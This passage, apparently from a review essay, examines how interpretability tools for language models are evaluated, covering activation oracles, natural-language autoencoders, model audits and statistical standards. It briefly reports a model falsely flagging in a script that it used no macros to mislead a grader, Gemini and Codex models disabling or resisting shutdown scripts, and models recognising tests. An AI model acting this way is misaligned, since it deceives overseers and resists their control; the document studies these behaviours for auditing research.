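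The contrastive vectors also did well in the steering experiments. In longer audits of 50 scenarios, at least two directions increased several kinds of worrying behaviour, including the contrast between fictional and real scenarios and the latent for fake or suspicious content. Writing two sentences to make a contrastive vector takes much less work than training an autoencoder, but someone has to suspect that fictional scenarios matter before writing them.

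Steering shows the effects of intervening on a model, not the causes of its ordinary behaviour. The researchers therefore took an earlier version of the model, which misbehaved more often, and collected ten of its responses to each of the 100 honeypot prompts. Among responses that did not mention a test, the activity of the four latents predicted which were harmful only slightly better than chance, so whatever these latents represent accounts for a small part of the variation in behaviour.

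### Turning activations into sentences

A latent's label is usually a few words, and someone has to work out what it implies. Two newer methods produce sentences directly. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to answer questions about another model's activations. To give the oracle an activation $\mathbf{v}$, they add it to the oracle's own activation $\mathbf{h}$ at a placeholder token in an early layer, after scaling it to the same length:

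$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} + \|\mathbf{h}\|\,\frac{\mathbf{v}}{\|\mathbf{v}\|}$$

The training questions have known answers. Some are about an instruction the other model received, such as what tone to adopt. Others are yes-or-no questions about a text, or questions about which words came just before or after the activation. The team then tested the oracle on models trained to hint at a secret word without ever saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. The prompts never contained the word, so the oracle could not have recovered it from them.

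In many other tasks, the answer can be worked out from the text. An oracle that has learned to predict neighbouring words can reconstruct the passage from an activation and answer from the reconstruction, which researchers call text inversion. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports that text inversion explains many apparent successes of publicly released oracles. The basic control is to see whether a language model answers equally well from the text alone, as in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*

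The released oracles were also often too vague to be proved wrong, and they invented details when pressed. In an example from the forum post *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, a model was counting circular arrangements of plates. The oracle mentioned arrangements of letters, which was relevant, but it also mentioned the letters in BANANA, which were not in the problem. BANANA is a common textbook example, so the oracle may have supplied it from its own knowledge. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) proposes partial remedies, such as better conversational training data and using activations from several layers at once.

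Natural-language autoencoders don't need questions. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two language models together. A verbalizer turns an activation into a few short paragraphs, and a reconstructor turns the paragraphs back into an activation. Training rewards descriptions that lead to a small squared error between the original and reconstructed activations.

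This objective doesn't require readable text, and in some early runs the text became garbled even as reconstruction improved. The team therefore first trains both models on summaries of the text leading up to each activation. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote these summaries when asked what a language model must be "thinking about" at that point. After this initial training, the descriptions stay readable, and explained variance rises from 0.3–0.4 to 0.6–0.8 during the main training. But the summaries introduce unknown biases, as the team acknowledges, and may be part of the reason the descriptions sound like thoughts.

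### A fault traced to the training data

Anthropic used natural-language autoencoders in its 2026 audit of Claude Opus 4.6. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. In one case, the autoencoders' descriptions mentioned Russian before the word "vodka" appeared in the prompt, and the model still answered in Russian when "vodka" was replaced with "champagne". Across five such conversations, the descriptions mentioned the language of the reply long before the reply began, and hardly ever mentioned other foreign languages.

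The researchers suspected faulty training examples, in which someone had translated a foreign-language prompt into English but left the reply in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples. This is stronger confirmation than was possible in the Claude Sonnet 4.5 audit, because the examples exist whether or not the descriptions are accurate. Finding them doesn't show that the autoencoder was necessary, since a researcher who saw only the replies might also have thought to search for English prompts paired with foreign-language answers.

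Most claims about a model's reasoning have no such record to check against. During training, Claude Mythos Preview broke an instruction not to use macros and put a flag in its script stating that it had used none. Descriptions of its activations presented the flag as an attempt to mislead a grader. The script shows that the flag was false, but the only evidence of the model's intention comes from the descriptions.

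### Checking the descriptions

A description that reconstructs an activation well identifies that activation but may not describe it well. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites an experiment by Chalnev, who independently developed a similar method. His descriptions identified the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, yet linear probes classified the same activations better than the verbalizer did.

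Reconstruction can also fail to reward true information. Suppose an activation is equally likely to be $(1, 0)$, $(-1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ or $(0, -1)$. Stating that it lies on the horizontal axis rules out half the possibilities, but the remaining two still average to zero. The best reconstruction of length 1 therefore has an expected squared error of 2 with or without this description, so including it does not improve the verbalizer's score. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to motivate a different objective, in which the reconstructor learns to remove noise from activations. On three models, this objective slowed the growth of unsupported claims during training.

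Lek and colleagues had a language model compare descriptions from four publicly released autoencoders with the source text. The model classified between 76% and 93% of the descriptions' claims as unsupported or contradicted. For example, one text gave Jonn Hart's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the description gave it as Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell. Some unsupported claims might still be true of the activation, which could encode a plan for the next sentence that doesn't appear in the text so far. But the activation is unlikely to have encoded three different real names for one man.

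The description did get the topic right. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues likewise found that claims about a text's theme were more often true than claims about details, and that claims repeated at neighbouring tokens were more reliable. They found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly constant during training, whereas Lek and colleagues found that it rose. The teams used different models and judges, but neither found that training reduced false claims. The advice to trust themes and repeated claims is based only on claims about the text, and nobody knows whether it holds for claims about the model's reasoning.

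Bazzani and Mossing (*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, 2026) built tests with known answers that come closer to such claims. In one, the small model Qwen3-8B guessed facts about writers, such as the native language of someone who had written an essay in English. Qwen was usually more accurate when given descriptions of its own activations than when given the essay, so the descriptions contained information that Qwen did not report when asked. But Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen when given only the text, so an auditor with access to a stronger model might not need the descriptions.

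In another test, a mark appeared beside the correct option in 30 multiple-choice questions and beside a wrong option in the last one. If Qwen got the last question wrong, the researchers removed the mark and asked again. If the answer changed, they attributed the error to the mark. A judge then tried to tell from a description whether the mark had caused the error. Scores improved only during the first 100 of 500 training steps, and changes to the method that improved most other scores didn't help. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done with a different prompt. This fits the earlier experiment in which no interpretability tool helped predict the effect of editing a prompt.

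We have no known answer for whether a model recognises that it is being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sampled 50 tokens from each of Claude Opus 4.6's responses and counted a response as "aware" if any of the 50 descriptions referred to a test. More than 5% of responses were aware on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test. In records of real programming work, two of 50 conversations (4%) counted as aware, and both were about designing evaluations. The rate rose when the team steered the model towards the idea of being tested and fell when they steered it away. It also tended to fall when they made prompts more realistic.

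*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) objects that a state representing artificial-looking prompts or benchmark formatting would move in the same way, even if the model had no belief about being tested. This is a good objection, and it applies equally to the "fake or suspicious content" latent in Claude Sonnet 4.5. It matters a great deal for the claim that a model behaves well because it thinks people are watching, but little for finding out which tests look unrealistic to the model.

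### Scoring discoveries

AuditBench can report a success rate because its designers know which behaviours there are to find. For an ordinary model, researchers can still score the process of discovery. They can start by writing down a prediction, and what would count as failure, before testing it. The search for mistranslated training examples was a real test because it could have found none. The steering experiments on Claude Sonnet 4.5 would have been stricter if the researchers had tuned the steering strengths on half the scenarios, recorded which directions should increase harmful actions, and then tested those predictions on the other half.

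An intervention is most convincing when its effect doesn't follow trivially from the change. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 for an odd number while its instructions stated that even numbers earned a reward, and it almost always gave an even one. They took the descriptions of one activation, changed "reward" to "penalty", converted both versions into activations, and steered with the difference. The model then gave odd numbers more often than when they steered with a random direction. The edit didn't include a request for odd numbers, so it probably changed how the model represented the reward. In an earlier experiment, they had replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" and got poems about mice, but that could have happened just because the direction promoted the word "mouse". However, the number-choosing behaviour was fragile and did not recur when the team used the public version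 of the model.

Researchers should also count false leads and the time spent on them. A case study such as the one on language switching describes a lead that worked, and readers can't tell how many others failed. A team that confirms 3 of 5 leads in a day has done better than one that confirms 3 of 60 in a month, although both could publish the same three case studies. Researchers should count computation too. A natural-language autoencoder writes about 500 tokens for every activation, so describing every token is impractical for conversations longer than about 10,000 tokens. Researchers then have to choose which tokens to describe, and may miss the important ones.

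To find out what a tool adds, a second team should investigate the same model with different tools. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this in the audit described earlier, and found that a tool's value depends on what else the auditors have. Natural-language autoencoders helped agents find a planted objective, both when the agents had no training data and when they could search all of it. A sparse autoencoder trained on general text did not reliably help in either case. But agents that could search only the data from the first stage of training often found the incriminating documents almost immediately by searching for phrases like "reward model", and natural-language autoencoders added nothing. These agents did better than agents with all the data, which mostly searched the later stages.

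Evaluators can also estimate how many problems two teams both missed, with a method that ecologists use to count animals. Suppose one team confirms 12 problems, the other confirms 10, and 6 are the same. The first team found 6 of the second team's 10, or 60%. If it found 60% of all problems, there are about 20, and since the teams found 16 between them, about 4 remain. This assumes that the teams' findings are independent. If both notice the same obvious problems and overlook the same subtle ones, the overlap will be too large and the estimate too low. Giving the teams different tools makes that less likely.

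## What a convincing interpretability metric would have to show

Giving audit teams different tools measures how useful the tools are. Some researchers think the field should judge its progress this way. Others think a method can succeed by explaining a model, even if nobody has a use for the explanation yet.

### The pragmatic standard and its critics

Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team cut back its work on sparse autoencoders in March 2025, and that December it announced a broader shift from ambitious reverse engineering to "pragmatic interpretability". The team wants researchers to choose an intermediate goal towards making artificial general intelligence go well, which it calls a North Star, and to measure progress on a "proxy task". Examples are finding the hidden goal of a model organism and predicting which changes to a prompt will stop an unwanted behaviour. A proxy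 task is therefore more like a downstream task than a proxy metric such as explained variance. The team also advises starting with the simplest methods, such as prompting, probing and reading the model's written reasoning, and designing new ones only after these have failed.

Their best argument comes from their own experience. They spent much of 2024 on autoencoders and found designs with lower reconstruction error, but they could not say what a lower error implied unless it reached zero. They learned far more by predicting that probes built on latents would generalize better to new data, because that prediction could be tested and turned out to be mostly wrong.

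Simple methods sometimes make further work unnecessary. The team investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro, while solving maths problems in a terminal, sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down. The model's written reasoning suggested that it was confused about whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown came first. When the team stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority, the model always allowed it.

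In *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, Yogesh replies that interpretability research can be judged by how well it helps us understand a model or by how much it improves a chosen metric, and that a method can improve the metric without improving understanding. If researchers use both standards at once, Yogesh expects them to choose which work to continue based on the metric. Interpretability research would then have to compete with methods that don't require the extra work of dealing with internals.

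A method can improve performance on a task without explaining what a model computes, as the introspection adapter did when it raised audit success on AuditBench. The DeepMind team replies that a proxy task can itself test understanding, because someone who claims to understand a mechanism can predict the effect of an intervention and then try it. This answers the objection in principle, but only for tasks that are hard to do without understanding, and an audit is not one if the auditor can get the model to state its hidden behavior.

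Even a well-chosen task can stop tracking its goal once people optimize for it, a problem known as Goodhart's law. The DeepMind team gives the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as a model writing that it should lie now. Such a detector could score perfectly on a benchmark and still miss strategic deception. The team advises researchers to keep looking for such gaps and to change the task when it stops tracking the goal, but critics point out that this advice doesn't explain how to tell when that has happened.

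Holding out a second task during development would help. If a detector improves from 60% to 90% on the first task but only from 60% to 62% on the second, most of the gain is probably specific to the first. But the second task must differ from the first in the ways that matter, and researchers have to guess what those are.

A different objection is that it's hard to predict when basic science will become useful, so a team that demands early results will abandon ideas that need longer. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, had argued a few months earlier that deep causal theories always lead to new techniques. He notes that number theory seemed irrelevant until modern encryption and that researchers once mocked neural networks as a dead end. The DeepMind team recommends limiting open-ended exploration to a fixed period, often about two weeks, and then checking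 whether it has produced anything that helps on a task, but number theory would have failed that check for centuries.

But a list of fields where basic research eventually proved useful can't show how often that happens, because it omits the fields where it never did. Potts also concedes that interpretability has not come close to making AI safer. When a version of GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic, people detected the problem from its behaviour, and as far as the public knows, nobody used mechanistic analysis to find the cause or fix it. The DeepMind team agree that some of the field should pursue curiosity-driven work, but disagree among themselves about how much. They also report that the Anthropic team behind the Claude Sonnet 4.5 audit finds objective tasks useful for checking a result at the end but not for guiding the research. The two sides may therefore disagree more about how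 soon a finding needs a test than about whether it needs one.

Some defenders of the ambitious programme also want stricter metrics. In *An ambitious vision for interpretability*, Leo Gao of OpenAI would require a circuit (a set of connected parts said to produce a behaviour) to be both necessary and sufficient for that behaviour, without making the model perform worse. He writes that the strongest metrics so far give every existing technique a score of exactly zero, so researchers have to start with weaker ones and gradually tighten them. A metric that gives every technique zero can't help researchers choose between them, but the random controls show that a weak metric may require very little.

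A strict metric for an explanation of one behaviour doesn't require anyone to understand the whole model. A commenter on *An ambitious vision for interpretability* gave a reason to doubt that anyone will, replying that full human understanding of a model is unattainable because models absorb more of the world's detail than a person can hold.

### A claim stated in advance

Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, propose a standard that both sides could accept. An interpretability claim should be falsifiable, meaning that some test could prove it wrong; reproducible, meaning that repeated runs identify the same mechanism; and predictive, meaning that it specifies what will happen under untested conditions. They rate four families of methods and find that none meets all three requirements.

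| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention | No | No | No |
| Probing | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

Concept bottleneck models make decisions through concepts that experts have chosen, and attention-based explanations show which tokens a model draws on. The ratings are judgements rather than measurements. It is debatable whether a whole family of methods can be falsifiable, because the same latent could support a vague claim that no result would contradict or a precise one that a single sentence could refute.

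An example from the paper shows why the timing of a claim matters. A model translates English into Spanish, and one neuron is active when the model chooses the masculine word for "doctor". In the toy training data, all the doctors are men and all the men are doctors, so "this neuron detects doctors" and "this neuron detects men" both fit every example. The first would suggest that the model infers gender from profession, while the second would not. A sentence about a woman who is a doctor would distinguish the two claims. Someone who has already committed to the first must expect the neuron to be active on that sentence, but someone who sees the result first can choose whichever description fits or invent an exception.

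The claim should also state how much of the model it covers. Barez and colleagues suggest reporting, for example, that a search found no deception circuit among the components with the top 10% of attribution scores, rather than that no such circuit exists. Otherwise readers may take a search of a small part of the model as assurance about all of it.

Claims about a model's intentions are especially hard to state in a testable form. Friedman and Duede (2026) argue in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that methods which map internal states onto beliefs, desires or intentions are too fragile to answer the field's central questions. Descriptions of Claude Mythos Preview's activations, for example, presented a false flag in a script as an attempt to mislead a grader. The researchers could have named a behaviour that would count against this reading, such as the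 model adding the same flag when it has good reason to think nobody will check the script.

### Random controls and tuned baselines

A random control has to score badly, or researchers may credit a method with structure that comes from the text, the scoring procedure or the number of latents. The control's score is also a better baseline than guessing. A Gemma Scope autoencoder scored 0.881 on sae-probes, while a random autoencoder of the same sparsity scored 0.745. If guessing scores 0.5, the trained autoencoder closes 76% of the gap between guessing and a perfect score, but only 53% of the gap between the control and a perfect score.

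The control also has to suit the claim. If removing 50 neurons stops a model from refusing requests, those neurons may be responsible for refusal, or the model may break when it loses any 50 neurons. Barez and colleagues therefore recommend also removing a random set of the same size and comparing the results. For a tool that describes activations in words, a model that reads only the text is a better control.

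A tuned baseline rules out that the new method did well only because the task was easy or because its designers gave it more resources. The baseline needs the same labelled examples, number of queries to the model and amount of tuning as the new method. AuditBench's comparison of black-box and white-box tools doesn't meet this standard, because the tools also ran on different inputs. The baseline should also include asking the model directly, because of the elicitation confounder.

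Equal computation is harder to define, because training an autoencoder takes a lot of initial work that later tasks can reuse. Suppose training one takes 1,000 hours of computing and staff time, after which each new concept takes 1 hour. A probe needs no such preparation but takes 5 hours per concept, mostly for labelling. The autoencoder saves time only after 250 concepts, but someone who can download a trained one saves time from the first concept. A fair comparison would report the total time with and without training, because users may be in either situation.

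### Differences larger than noise

An apparent improvement may be due to chance in the researchers' choice of runs or models. The minimum reliable difference accounts for one source of noise, the variation between repeated scores of the same autoencoder. Comparisons across many models have a second source, because a tool may help on some models and hurt on others.

Suppose a tool raises audit success by an average of 5 percentage points across 56 models, and the improvement has a standard deviation of 20 points between models. The standard error is $20/\sqrt{56} = 2.67$. For a 95% interval, we multiply this by 2.00, the value from the t distribution with 55 degrees of freedom:

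$$5 \pm 2.00 \times \frac{20}{\sqrt{56}} = 5 \pm 5.4$$

The interval runs from −0.4 to 10.4, so the data are just about compatible with a tool that does nothing.

This calculation treats the 56 models as independent. In AuditBench they are 14 behaviours in four versions each, and a tool that helps find flattery in one version will probably help find it in the others. It is safer to average the four versions and treat the 14 behaviours as the sample. If the behaviour averages have a standard deviation of 15 points, then

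$$5 \pm 2.16 \times \frac{15}{\sqrt{14}} = 5 \pm 8.7$$

and the interval runs from −3.7 to 13.7. If the four versions had been unrelated, averaging would have cut the standard deviation from 20 to 10. It fell only to 15, which means that the 56 models are worth about 25 independent ones.

More runs, or more versions of each behaviour, would help only a little. They average away the differences between versions but leave the variation that the versions share, which is about 13 points in this example. Even with unlimited runs and versions, the interval would be about ±7.5. Adding behaviours would help more. With about 38 behaviours, an average improvement of 5 points would be distinguishable from zero if the standard deviation stayed at 15.

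The wider interval is the right one for a claim that the tool helps find behaviours of this general kind, while a claim about these 14 behaviours alone needs to allow only for measurement noise. If the real standard deviations are similar to the invented ones used here, the best black-box tool's lead of 22.5 points over chat alone on AuditBench is well outside the noise, but the average losses of 3 to 4 points from white-box tools are not. An interval that includes zero doesn't show that a tool is useless, since the wider one above also includes an improvement of 13 points.

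### Agreement with known answers

A metric can be perfectly repeatable and still measure the wrong thing. For example, explained variance can be high even when an autoencoder has missed most of the true features. Researchers discovered this by building data whose true features they knew, and repeating the measurement would not have revealed it.

A useful test is to build a perfect method for artificial data and see where the metric ranks it. SCR ranked a perfect autoencoder below 11 of 35 trained ones, which is strong evidence against the metric. Passing such a test is weaker evidence in a metric's favor, because the metric may work only on data that resemble the artificial data.

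### Unseen cases

An explanation can fit every example its author looked at and fail on others, as the description of the "living room" latent did when the text was in French. Researchers therefore have to test explanations on cases that weren't used to produce them, preferably including some of a different kind. The test can be a prediction of what the model will do or what will happen when someone intervenes.

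For interventions, Barez and colleagues define two scores. Let $P$ be the model's normal performance on a behaviour, $P_{-S}$ its performance when reference values replace the activations of a set of components $S$, and $P_{S}$ its performance when reference values replace everything except $S$. Then

$$\text{necessity} = 1 - \frac{P_{-S}}{P}, \qquad \text{sufficiency} = \frac{P_{S}}{P}$$

Suppose normal performance is 0.9, and either of two components can produce the behaviour by itself. Removing one leaves performance at 0.9, so its necessity is 0. Keeping only that one also gives 0.9, so its sufficiency is 1. A researcher who only removed components one at a time would conclude that neither mattered. If the behaviour instead requires both components, removing one or keeping only one reduces performance to 0, so each has a necessity of 1 and a sufficiency of 0.

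High sufficiency is easy to achieve by making $S$ very large. The whole model is sufficient for everything it does, but it is not an explanation. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, therefore separates completeness from minimality. It also recommends adding prompts designed to expose alternative mechanisms, since a circuit that is sufficient on one family of prompts may not be the one the model uses on another.

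A third score, specificity, divides the effect on the target behaviour by the total effect on the target and a set of control behaviours. If an intervention changes the target by 0.4 and a single control by 0.1, its specificity is 0.8. With four controls that each change by 0.1, the same intervention has a specificity of 0.5. Because the score depends on the controls, researchers have to choose them before they see the results.

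### Other models

The explanation of why Gemini resisted shutdown passed a good test, since changing the prompt changed the behaviour. But when the research group Palisade gave the same instruction to some of OpenAI's Codex models, the models occasionally still resisted. An effect found in one model may depend on how its developers trained it, so testing other models guards against overgeneralizing.

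Which findings should recur depends on the claim. If a paper recommends a method, the method's advantage over the baseline should reappear in other models, though nobody should expect a particular latent to. A claim about how Claude Sonnet 4.5 responds to artificial-looking tests needs to hold only for that model, but it should still hold if the random seed or training text changes. Lee and colleagues point out that the concepts an autoencoder finds depend on its training data, and give the example of a refusal feature that held up on chats but not on web text.

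Some results fail to replicate because the original code never produced them. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026) proposes reviewing interpretability research by running its code, since a reviewer who reads only the write-up can't tell whether the experiments support its claims. Its system, MechEvalAgent, uses AI agents to check whether the work is coherent and reproducible and whether its findings generalize. The team applied it to 30 pieces of research by people and AI agents.

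### Realism against known answers

Some of these requirements conflict, most seriously known answers and realism, because researchers usually know an answer only if they planted it themselves.

| Setting | What researchers know | Why the result may not transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial activations, as in SynthSAEBench | Every feature | No model produced or reads the activations |
| Planted decision rules, as in Pando | The rule, but not how the model computes it | Each field corresponds to particular words |
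| Planted behaviours, as in AuditBench | The behaviour | Narrow training may leave unusual traces |
| Ordinary models | Only what later evidence confirms | The model tested may be unlike future ones |

The DeepMind team leans towards studying realistic models. They leave toy models and purpose-built model organisms off their list of good places to explore, because researchers can easily end up studying quirks of how those models were built. Yet one of their example proxy tasks is finding a model organism's hidden goal, presumably because nobody could score the answer for an ordinary model.

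Training a known behaviour into a model can also introduce unrelated differences that a detector can use to identify the model. In a forum post about probes, Boxo points out that different model organisms may write at different lengths, in different styles or in different languages. A detector might then separate deceptive models from honest ones by their style. Researchers can test for this by training another model on text of the same length and style that lacks the deceptive behaviour. If the detector flags that model too, it has probably learned to detect the style.

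No design removes the conflict, but the two kinds of evidence are useful for different purposes. Known answers are best for rejecting metrics. If a metric gives a low score to a perfect method, researchers have little reason to trust that metric on a model where they can't check the answer. Ordinary models are better for deciding whether a method that has passed such tests is worth using. When a method's results differ between the two settings, as they might if it recovers artificial features well but never helps an auditor, researchers should investigate the difference instead of averaging the results.

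Other conflicts are easier to manage. Researchers can reconcile discovery with stating claims in advance by exploring half the data freely and testing the resulting claims on the other half, though this leaves less data for each step. Completeness conflicts with readability because a full account of a behaviour may involve thousands of components. *From Approximation to Emergence* notes that a stronger sparsity penalty can make features look cleaner while discarding information needed for a faithful explanation. Researchers can at least report how much of the behaviour is lost at each level of simplification.

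Each requirement adds to the cost. Many academic groups couldn't afford to test forty planted behaviours with several seeds, tuned baselines and a second family of models. They could still make a narrower claim, such as that a tool helped on the particular behaviours and model tested.

### Why one score cannot serve every claim

A latent can deserve a high score on one of these questions and a low score on another: whether it is a true feature, whether its description predicts behaviour, and whether it helps with a task.

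Suppose that nearly all the emails threatening a lawsuit in an inbox come from law firms, and that a latent labelled "legal threats" responds to law firms' letterheads. It sorts the inbox almost perfectly, so a metric of usefulness should give it perhaps 0.95. In new text, it misses threats from angry neighbours and activates on a law firm's party invitation, so a metric of description quality should give it about 0.2. Correcting the label to "letterheads" would raise the second score without changing the first. Neither score shows whether the model has its own unit for letterheads, or whether it uses this direction when it writes a reply.

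The first latent's two scores average 0.575. A second latent that scores 0.6 for usefulness and 0.55 for its description has the same average, but someone sorting this inbox should prefer the first and someone studying the model should prefer the second. Changing the weights would make the average more useful to one of these people and less useful to the other.

Each claim also depends most on a different requirement. Known answers matter most for true features, because no task score can establish that a model has a particular unit. For a description, the decisive evidence is prediction on unseen text, compared with a random control. A claim of usefulness depends mainly on the comparison with a tuned baseline, and a tool can pass that test without anyone knowing why it works. Barez and colleagues advise reporting all five dimensions of their framework, along with failures and baseline comparisons.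 They acknowledge that this takes substantial resources and that any threshold for success will be somewhat arbitrary.
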